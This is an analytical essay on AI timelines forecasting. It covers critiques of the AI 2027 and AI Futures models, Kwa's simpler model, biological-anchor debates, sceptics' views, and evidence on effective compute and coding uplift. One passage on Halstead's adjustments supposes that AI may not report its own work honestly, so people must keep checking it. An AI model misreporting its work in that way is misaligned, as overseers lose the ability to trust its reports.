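The supplement's second method begins with the date when AI matches the best humans on the RE-Bench research problems. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which put that date between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the curve was not in the code. The forecasters had entered their own ranges, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first accused them of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then apologised after learning that a table included them. The forecasters said the curve had informed their judgement, and they clarified the text.

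A graph on the AI 2027 website caused more trouble, because Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared versions of it and pointed out that new AI models seemed to fit its curve. The caption said that each doubling of the horizon got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the curve. The AI 2027 team later discovered that even the 15% was wrong, because the code had applied it to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. They apologised and added real simulations to the graph. But they thought titotal exaggerated the problem, because the model's typical simulation had lower horizons for 2025 than the curve did, so the new results would have looked even more like evidence for short timelines if compared with that simulation.

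The next table gives their replies to several other objections.

| Objection | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% reduction has no range of uncertainty | Accepted | Lifland added a range in his May update |
| The starting horizon has no range either | Plausible, but the effect would be small | No correction |
| Shorter delays before release don't support superexponential growth | Accepted | The authors removed the argument |
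| The "exponential" trend speeds up once AI helps with research | The confusion was reasonable | They added a qualification |
| The model has too many parameters for so few data points | Leaving factors out would mean guessing their effect afterwards | Still disputed |

The objection about release delays is easy to check. If companies used to hold models back for seven months and now do so for one, release dates make progress look faster than it was. The original supplement treated the shrinking delay as a reason to expect acceleration.

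The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting all the problems they had found and a few smaller ones moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

They still disagree about what such a model is good for. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without a strong theoretical justification or a tested fit to data. He offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that can survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the recommendation but argued that people can't follow it without probabilities. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess how likely AI is to make the degree worthless, even if they never write down a number.

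### What moved the date by five years

When the AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, the date calculated from Lifland's median inputs became about five years later. Roughly three of those years came from changes to the model's structure, with two due to a smaller effect of AI assistance and one due to including the computing power that experiments need.

The other two came from changed numbers. The AI Futures Project attributes only 0.6 of a year to the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the old inputs had predicted.

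The two years from AI assistance have two causes. The old equations implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the help lasted, even though further improvements should get harder to find. The modellers hadn't noticed this assumption. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The bug caused about half of the overestimate, and an optimistic choice of formula caused the rest.

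The model's output changed by five years, but Lifland's own median moved only about half as far, partly because his earlier forecast already allowed for mistakes like these. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new median, which makes the change look larger than it was.

### Kwa's model with eight parameters

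Kwa thought the new model was still far too sensitive to the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to the previous one's. Changing this ratio can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The formula for the superexponential curve shows why. With a first doubling of 5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months if the ratio is 0.9, after 100 months if it is 0.95, after more than 40 years if it is 0.99, and never if it is 1. The website presents the ratio as an ordinary input, but the ratio also determines which kind of curve the model uses.

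Kwa's alternative, which METR published in February 2026, has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It consists of two equations:

yearly increase in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ CS)^v)

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each person counts for 1/(1 − f) people. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and a higher β means improvements get harder to find more quickly. In the second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (C × S) grows. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how steep the curve is.

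Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute has to grow by 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude to raise f from 50% to 99%. Kwa assumed that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. At those rates, the increase would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, before counting any acceleration from automation. At 99%, each person counts as a hundred people, but with Kwa's values of α this multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5.

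The two most influential parameters are v and β. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median date for 99% automation only from 2032 to 2034. Kwa concluded that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications", and that any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Other models partly support this. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median inputs give a date of 2034, and that Davidson's model with newer data gives one in the late 2020s or early 2030s. But these models are not independent. Kwa chose parameter values partly by looking at other timelines models, and approximated the AI Futures Model's forecast of computing power after 2030.

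The milestones also differ. In Kwa's equations f never reaches 100%, so an Automated Coder never arrives. A similar date for a different event is only weak evidence that the two models agree. Kwa's model doesn't test the larger model's conclusions about takeoff, because it has no separate variable for research taste. It also avoids the disputed ratio by assuming no superexponential growth in time horizons, but that assumption doesn't help decide whether 2028 or 2049 is the better date.

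In the comments on the METR note, an author of the AI Futures Model said Kwa's results implied implausibly high confidence that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that a forecast that took everything into account would be less certain, but argued that coding uplift might already be evidence against a date as late as 2049. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the S-shaped curve must be fairly steep. AI would then be able to do 95% of the work at a time horizon of 14 years, well below the 125 years in the other author's median estimate, and probably before 2045.

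The AI Futures author replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or about whether automation follows such a curve. Kwa agreed that they needed better data. Replacing time horizons with uplift had ended the argument about the ratio, but they still had to argue about the shape of a curve.

### Signs that structure is the crux

Two people who suspect that they disagree about equations can compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of swapping their inputs. The difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's doubling times in April 2026 added up to about five months over ten doublings, while the structural changes of December 2025 made a difference of about three years. However, a change that both parties accept doesn't explain why they disagree. Correcting the nine-month bug ended one argument between titotal and the authors, but they still disagree about which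 growth curve to use, and that choice can move the date by many years.

People may also reject what a model produces from their own inputs, as the superforecasters did when their direct forecasts were far below the result from Cotra's model. This doesn't always mean the equations are wrong. In December 2025, Kokotajlo noticed that the AI Futures Model clashed with his intuition that an Automated Coder was less than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably at fault and mostly followed the model. It helps to ask which input the person would change to get the date they believe. If no plausible value gives that date, they probably reject the model's structure.

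Another sign is that an input has no agreed meaning outside the model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on certain easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. The author, who works on AI safety, had expected a factor of four. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. Two people could therefore enter the same time horizon into the model while thinking of very different AI systems.

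The horizon needed for an Automated Coder is even less clear. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether AI would need a horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of ten doublings. Measuring current AI more accurately wouldn't settle this, because the forecasters first have to agree on what a horizon of 100 years would mean.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. He also expected little evidence on takeoff speeds in the following year. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress brought the group's forecasts forward in November 2026, but measuring research speed cannot resolve Tadepalli's objection to how the model gets from AI research to every other field.

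## Views that no setting of a compute-based model can express

Someone who expects transformative AI around 2080 can get that date from a compute-based model by raising the compute requirement. Suppose the largest training run of 2026 uses 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. In the simplest model, the user then has to enter a requirement of 10⁵⁴ FLOP, which is 13 orders of magnitude above Cotra's anchor for the whole of evolution and more than almost any sceptic believes AI needs.

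The entry also commits the sceptic to conclusions they would reject. If compute growth doubled to one order of magnitude a year, the model's date would move to 2053. But someone who thinks researchers still lack a crucial idea would have no reason to change their forecast, and no interest in a better estimate of the compute requirement.

The two forecasts also differ in their near-term probabilities, although both have a median of 2080. If the missing idea is equally likely to turn up in any year, that median means a chance of about 1.3% a year, or 12% by 2036. A compute requirement of 10⁵⁴, give or take three orders of magnitude, rules out any date before 2074, so only the first forecast gives anyone a reason to prepare for the 2030s.

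### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks the approach to building AI will change before anyone succeeds. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes imaginary arguments with earlier forecasters, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. He was nearly right about the supercomputers, but human-level AI didn't follow.

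Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things:

1. How much computing power is available
2. How much researchers know about building minds
3. How much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they have no measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. He thinks comparisons with the brain don't help because AI will use computation differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers have a 20-watt power supply.

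Cotra's spreadsheet has an input for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky objected that it treats future methods as faster versions of present ones. He argued that the same approach, applied to the past, implies that researchers could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times as much computation. But in 2006 they could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, so extra computation helped them little. The winning entry in a 2007 round of Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results from one much larger model.

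A modeller could add a chance of a discovery that suddenly cuts the compute requirement. In the straight-line arithmetic for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, a thousandfold cut in 2030 would bring the date forward from 2043 to about 2035. On AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo wondered about a similar change to the time-horizon trend, giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope. The equations are easy to write, but the modeller would have to choose the yearly chance and the size of the cut, and Yudkowsky's point is that nobody knows either.

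He did sketch a version himself. The route to AI that needs the most compute is to repeat evolution, which he put at about 10⁴³ operations, and the lowest biological estimate is the compute needed to run one brain. As researchers learn more, the requirement falls from the first figure towards the second, and current training methods have already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. But he called this a clever argument for people determined to use biology, and advised against estimating how fast the requirement would keep falling.

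### Bounds instead of a best guess

Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism but still finds the biological anchors useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes, and that computation probably isn't the only obstacle. He contrasts her model, which leaves out already identifiable factors that are almost certain to matter, with climate models, which he understands to include every major factor that could affect temperature.

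He therefore uses it to judge which probabilities are defensible. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation for a single attempt. By 2100, in the same projections, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. They would also have had decades to solve the other problems.

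| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

This lets sceptics who reject a model's equations still use it without entering false numbers. They have to explain why AI would still be missing in a year when computation is so plentiful.

Yudkowsky replied that the calculation sets an upper limit on the computation required only if the method would work at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that the design of OpenAI's GPT models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against the pessimism behind this guess. But developers also changed how they train and run their models, so this progress isn't a clean test of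 it.

He admitted in the dialogue that his position had a gap. If the method might never work, Cotra's date could be too early as well as too late, so he couldn't also call it a predictable overestimate. He settled on claiming that the biological estimate provides very little information about timing and, separately, that his own picture of AI, which doesn't depend on that estimate, implies her dates are too late.

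Karnofsky's early bounds have fared worst. He would have had trouble sympathising with anyone who gave more than 50% by 2036. In the debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress explains part of this, since slow progress makes early dates look impossible. That error doesn't affect the late bounds, which depend on whether plentiful computation is enough. Faster progress only makes computation plentiful sooner.

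### Alexander's verdict, and a dispute about it

Writing on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander judged that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened. He counted only two breaks in the trends of modern AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander thought the second break mattered but was too small to count as a new paradigm.

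Alexander gave Yudkowsky more credit for the date. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. AI would therefore arrive early, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes the verdict on paradigms. It points out that GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. Longer computation at run time made up much of the difference, and the author considers this exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. A commenter replied that longer run-time computation had given about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon becomes more expensive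 than hiring people, so it hardly changes the long-run trend.

A compute-based model can represent the unexpected move towards run-time computation, whether or not that move counts as a paradigm shift. Davidson's model already had an input for trading run-time computation against training computation in January 2023, well before the move. Cotra's spreadsheet can't represent the change because it counts only training computation.

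The same critic argues more generally that if a calculation multiplies five guesses and each is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four to five. This partial cancellation is not enough if one guess is wildly wrong. Cotra's error was in a yearly rate, which compounds. After ten years, algorithms that improve by 200% a year are more than 4,000 times further ahead than algorithms that improve by 30% a year.

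### Nostalgebraist on Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model rested mostly on one assumption, that the price of computation would keep falling as it had under Moore's law. If computation becomes cheap enough, even an extremely wasteful way of building AI becomes affordable.

This is largely right with Cotra's inputs. Freezing the price of computation at its 2025 level moves the date from 2043 to after 2200 in the straight-line arithmetic for the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithms and spending both reach their limits before then, so only economic growth can make up the remaining shortfall in computation.

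Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has such background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth. He also thinks AI will arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption has turned out not to matter much. The arithmetic supports him once the rate of algorithmic progress is corrected. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020 and can keep improving without limit, the medium-horizon training run becomes affordable in 2032 if compute prices keep falling, and in late 2033 if they stay fixed.

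Nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander now considers this the more important criticism. Unlike Yudkowsky's objection, both of nostalgebraist's points concern inputs that users could change in the spreadsheet, so a sceptic like nostalgebraist could have used Cotra's model to argue against her date.

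### A missing ingredient

Other sceptics think current methods lack an ability that more computation won't supply. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in June 2025 that the bottleneck was continual learning, meaning learning on the job as a new employee does. That October, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on Patel's podcast that AGI was still a decade away. In November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research.

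Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw evidence that a system that learns as people do was not close. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel. Most of that effort would be wasted if such a system were close, because the system could learn those skills on the job.

A model can represent a missing ingredient as a second condition. AI then arrives once developers have enough computation and someone has found the ingredient, so the arrival date is the later of those two dates. This adds one line to the model. People disagree about whether AI can help find the ingredient.

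Suppose human researchers alone would need 40 years to find the missing ingredient. If AI that lacks it makes research ten times as fast starting in three years, the remaining 37 years of work take 3.7 years, and the ingredient is found in less than seven years. If AI speeds up coding but doesn't help with new ideas, finding it still takes 40 years. Two people can therefore agree that the ingredient is missing and disagree by about 33 years over when it will be found.

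Kokotajlo takes the first side in his reply. On the AI Futures Project's blog in December 2025, he named continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limitations of current AI, and said he wouldn't be surprised if developers had come only a small fraction of the way to human level. But he doubted that AI needs either ability to automate AI research. A company could instead retrain its models regularly, let them keep very large files of notes, and pool what all the deployed copies learn. He expected the new paradigms to follow soon after research accelerated.

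In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defends a revised forecast of superintelligence by 2030 while still maintaining that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The belief that today's models lack these abilities is therefore compatible with very different dates, and a user of a compute-based model who entered it as a higher compute requirement would misrepresent it.

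### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most of the delay comes after the invention. They expect AI's transformative effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of their argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products companies build with it, such as an AI code editor. Early adoption comes next, and then a longer period in which people and organisations adapt. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't establish whether a product is useful.

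Compute-based models define their milestones in a way that leaves out most of the time organisations need to adopt AI. Davidson, for example, counts a task as one AI can "readily" perform only if organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Someone who expects those changes to take 30 years can accept every number in his model and still disagree about when the economy will change. Adding a delay between ability and use would represent that view and make it clear that the two sides may agree about the ability.

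A stronger form of the view is harder to add. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* understands Narayanan to expect AGI only after people have used AI extensively in the real world, in which case slow adoption would also delay invention. If AI had to go through four rounds of real use, each taking five years because hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, AGI would be at least 20 years away however fast computation grew. A modeller would need an equation in which ability depends on accumulated use, and there are no measurements like METR's from which to estimate it.

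The same commenter reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Few observations short of that would separate the two camps, because they expect similar things in the near term. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agree in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave mostly like a normal tool.

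In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their thesis surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They argued that if one product update can change someone's view of AI's whole trajectory, that view can't have had much evidence behind it. They describe the two positions as worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to those who hold it. A shared model is of limited help to these people, since each side will think the other's equations leave out the main thing.

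### Erdil's position

Erdil has built compute-based models, yet his median date for full automation is 2040, six years later than the date from GATE's median inputs.

Erdil's reasons partly concern obstacles that nobody has found yet. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded a company together to automate work, argued that AGI was still three decades away and that even reasoning models lacked the intelligence of animals. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett debated how many such obstacles remain. Barnett thought perhaps one or two, but Erdil replied that it had taken about nine orders of magnitude of extra computation in a decade to master games, language and mathematics. He said that another three by 2030 might solve one more problem, which might not be the one that mattered.

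A compute-based model can express some of this. If overcoming each remaining obstacle takes three orders of magnitude more computation, and computation grows by half an order of magnitude a year, each obstacle adds six years. Barnett's two obstacles would then take 12 years, and five would take 30. Erdil could enter the total as a compute requirement, and he would accept the implication that faster growth in computation would bring AI sooner. The number of undiscovered obstacles is still a guess and could be large.

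By November 2026, Erdil was describing his disagreement with Kokotajlo as being about the chance of a software-only singularity within three years, which some models do include. In the conversation hosted by Patel, he explained that such a singularity would require AI systems to keep making research more efficient through many orders of magnitude before the process fizzled out. It might produce ten years of progress in six months.

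Erdil's and Kokotajlo's different probabilities for the singularity can account for most of the distance between their medians. Suppose Erdil's probability is 15%, the middle of his 10–20% range, and full automation follows quickly if the singularity happens. For his median to be 2040, another 35 percentage points must come from the 85% of cases without a singularity, so he gives about a 41% chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases. If he raised the 15% to 50%, just below Kokotajlo's figure, and changed nothing else, his median would drop to 2029. In the AI Futures Model, a user could represent Erdil's doubt about the singularity by lowering the returns to research. GATE has no input that could represent it.

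The two men agreed that the difference in probability wasn't huge, and that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Their medians make the disagreement look larger. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2023, he said that seeing an AI quickly learn an unfamiliar game would move him substantially towards shorter timelines.

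### What the users of a model add by hand

The AI Futures forecasters make adjustments for what they think their equations leave out. The table lists the main adjustments from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post and August 2026 update.

| Omitted factor | Forecaster | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered mistakes in the model | Lifland, Halstead | Later Automated Coder |
| Data that improves more slowly than algorithms | Lifland | Slightly later Automated Coder |
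| AI whose judgement or alignment lags behind its technical skill | Halstead | Possibly later Automated Coder |
| Higher spending by AI companies than the model's data suggest | Halstead | Earlier Automated Coder |
| AI that speeds up chip research, chip production and the economy | Lifland, Halstead | Faster takeoff |
| A shift to research that needs less computing power | Lifland | Faster takeoff |

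Lifland had also allowed for mistakes in the AI 2027 model. It gave him a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved his forecast to 2030 on instinct. A year later he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance for the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

In December 2025, Lifland's adjustments added about a year and a half to the model's median wait of five years. Narayanan and Kapoor, or someone who thinks AI still lacks a necessary ingredient, would add decades. The difference roughly measures how much the two sides disagree about the model itself, apart from its inputs. They agree more than Lifland's median suggests, because he delayed his 90th percentile by much more than his median. Kokotajlo kept the model's median that December but widened the range on both sides, and left a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.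 Forecasts like these can represent most long-timeline sceptics' views only as small probabilities of a late arrival.

Halstead's point about alignment is the least settled of the adjustments. If companies can't trust AI to report its own work honestly, people have to keep checking it, which reduces the benefit of its technical skill. Past data on coding uplift already reflect this problem. But if technical skill improves faster than trustworthiness, the problem will limit AI's benefit more than it has so far, and the uplift trend will slow.

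Since August 2026, the forecasts have assumed no deliberate slowdown, so they leave out politics entirely. Before then, the supplementary materials from AI Futures Project implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite.

A reader who expects governments to intervene therefore has to adjust the forecast further. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Someone who accepts that figure, but sees a 30% chance that governments will halt development before the milestone and keep it halted past April 2030, should forecast 63%. The August version of the model can estimate how much a given cut in computing power would slow progress, but users have to judge for themselves how likely such a cut is.

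## Which inputs evidence can settle

Once two people have traced their disagreement to a few inputs, they can look for evidence about those inputs. Researchers have already measured some, such as yearly growth in effective compute. Others, such as coding uplift, are measurable in principle, but different methods give conflicting answers. Nobody can observe how much computation transformative AI requires until someone builds it.

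### Growth in effective compute

Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's newer figures, much faster than the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson assumed, in a comparison published on Astral Codex Ten. Each year, training runs used 3.6 times as much computation (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence) and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. A developer five orders of magnitude short of the effective compute it needs would take nine years to catch up at the old rate and just under five at the new one.

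The forecasters had assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold, which explains roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in orders of magnitude. Slower growth in computation explains the rest.

Crox's 2025 re-run of Davidson's model makes a larger correction, from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold. The 2.5-fold figure comes from the default settings of Davidson's playground, where training computation roughly doubles each year, whereas the 3.6-fold figure implies that computation grows 2.8-fold, with nearly the same rate of algorithmic progress. The corrected figures differ because Crox used Epoch AI's direct estimate that training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, while Alexander got a lower figure by multiplying separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of training runs.

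Cotra's caution explains only part of her error about algorithms. The image-recognition study she relied on implied that algorithms improved 1.7-fold a year, and the optimisation-software data she also cited implied 1.9-fold. Even without her cautious adjustment, her estimate would have been well below threefold. Later researchers found that the measured rate can vary by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching an image classifier from 2012 was an easy task, on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements.

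### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

Crox changed two of Davidson's inputs, the growth rate and the effective compute needed for full automation. The table gives the date of full automation for each combination.

| Growth in effective compute | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

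The lower requirement comes from an estimate of what AI could already do. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson's model has six orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so Crox could work out how much more full automation would require.

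Crox attributed about half of the change in the forecast to the growth figures, but averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed attributes about four of the eleven years to the growth figures and about seven to the lower requirement. So most of the revision depends on the input with less data behind it. Crox's evidence for the 2.5% included a METR test in which AI matched researchers who had four hours for a problem, but he admitted that the figure was hard to ground empirically.

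The exact percentage has a limited effect on the forecast. If AI could automate only 1% of research tasks, the requirement would rise to about 10³³ FLOP, a delay of eight months at 12-fold annual growth. Widening the gap between 1% and 100% from six orders of magnitude to eight, as Crox did in a conservative scenario, adds almost two years at the same growth rate. Nobody can measure that gap yet because AI has not crossed most of it.

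Crox then assumed slower growth in computation and algorithms from 2025 onward, since training runs would otherwise soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The final forecast averaged about 2030, with an aggressive scenario of 2026, a central one of 2027–2028 and a conservative one of 2035.

### Coding uplift in experiments

METR (2026) has run two experiments on how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, so a difference in average time should come from the AI and not from the kind of task.

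In an early 2025 experiment, 16 developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A second experiment, begun in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. These results correspond to speed-up factors of 1.22 and 1.04. The AI Futures Project says that Kokotajlo's lowest plausible value for current uplift, 1.04, comes from this experiment.

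METR considers the second set of results a probable lower bound and only very weak evidence about how much the speed-up has grown. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. AI probably helps most with the work of these developers and with these tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

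A newer study design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

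That result is useful for estimating a trend, but the AI Futures Project's simple model takes as an input the doubling time of uplift minus 1, which also depends on how much the older AI speeds people up compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast, Fable 5 makes them 2.2 times as fast, and uplift minus 1 has doubled about two and a half times. If Opus 4.6 made them 3 times as fast, it has doubled only about once. Forecasters therefore still need the comparison with unaided work, which is becoming harder to make.

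Faster coding also doesn't guarantee faster results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose by less. With AI agents, reviewing code took longer and more changes needed revision, so review became the bottleneck.

### What staff report

Surveys give much higher figures than the experiments.

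| Who answered | Period or AI model | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 1.25 (median) |
| 16 Anthropic staff | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 2.5 (mean) |
| 130 Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 (geometric mean) |
| 349 technical workers, mostly outside AI companies | February–April 2026 | 3 (median) |

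Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly uplift is growing is based partly on the Anthropic figures. But Anthropic asked different groups and averaged their answers differently, so part of the rise may be due to those differences rather than to AI. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

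METR (2026) surveyed 349 workers and distinguished the speed of their work from its value, because AI can make people much faster at tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Respondents reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. They put the value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months. Using that doubling time with Kokotajlo's other inputs lengthens the simple model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 21 months to about 29.

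These answers could be too high as well. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could see public work from two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of people contacted by email responded, so enthusiasts could easily be overrepresented.

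Researchers who use work records don't have to ask people for an estimate, but they still need a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had a language model make that guess for 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings on those tasks ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

Kwa used the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's contributors to estimate that AI had raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold. This estimate may be too high, partly because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first experiment, finished changes had between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when developers could use AI. If AI makes code at Anthropic 1.83 times as long for the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the estimated gain in research output falls to roughly twofold. Researchers may also be writing code of little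 value because it has become easy or fun.

### How much the uplift dispute matters

In the AI Futures Project's simple model, with Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months, a current uplift of 1.55 puts the Automated Coder about 26 months away and an uplift of 4 puts it 13 months away. The disputed difference in uplift therefore changes the forecast by about a year.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt's best guess is that Mythos made them about 1.55 times as productive. If he learned that the true figure was 4, his median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to 1.3. He would mostly conclude that AI was already closer to the milestone than he had thought, so he would revise other inputs too. He calls the current level of uplift a "particularly tractable empirical crux".

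People first need to agree on what they are measuring. Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 means that AI helps a company as much as making all its staff work 1.55 times as fast would without AI. A fourfold uplift by that definition is worth much more than having four times as many staff, because large groups are harder to coordinate. It also doesn't mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

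They may then disagree about how much the uplift speeds up AI progress. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast. He assumes that research output rises with labour to the power of 0.55, and that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress. He considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress between 1.35 and 2.1 times as fast. He thinks a company needs an uplift of about 5 to double the pace of progress, and estimates that the figure would be about 8 under the AI Futures Model. Anthropic suggested that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be an uplift of around 40 if the staff survey is taken literally.

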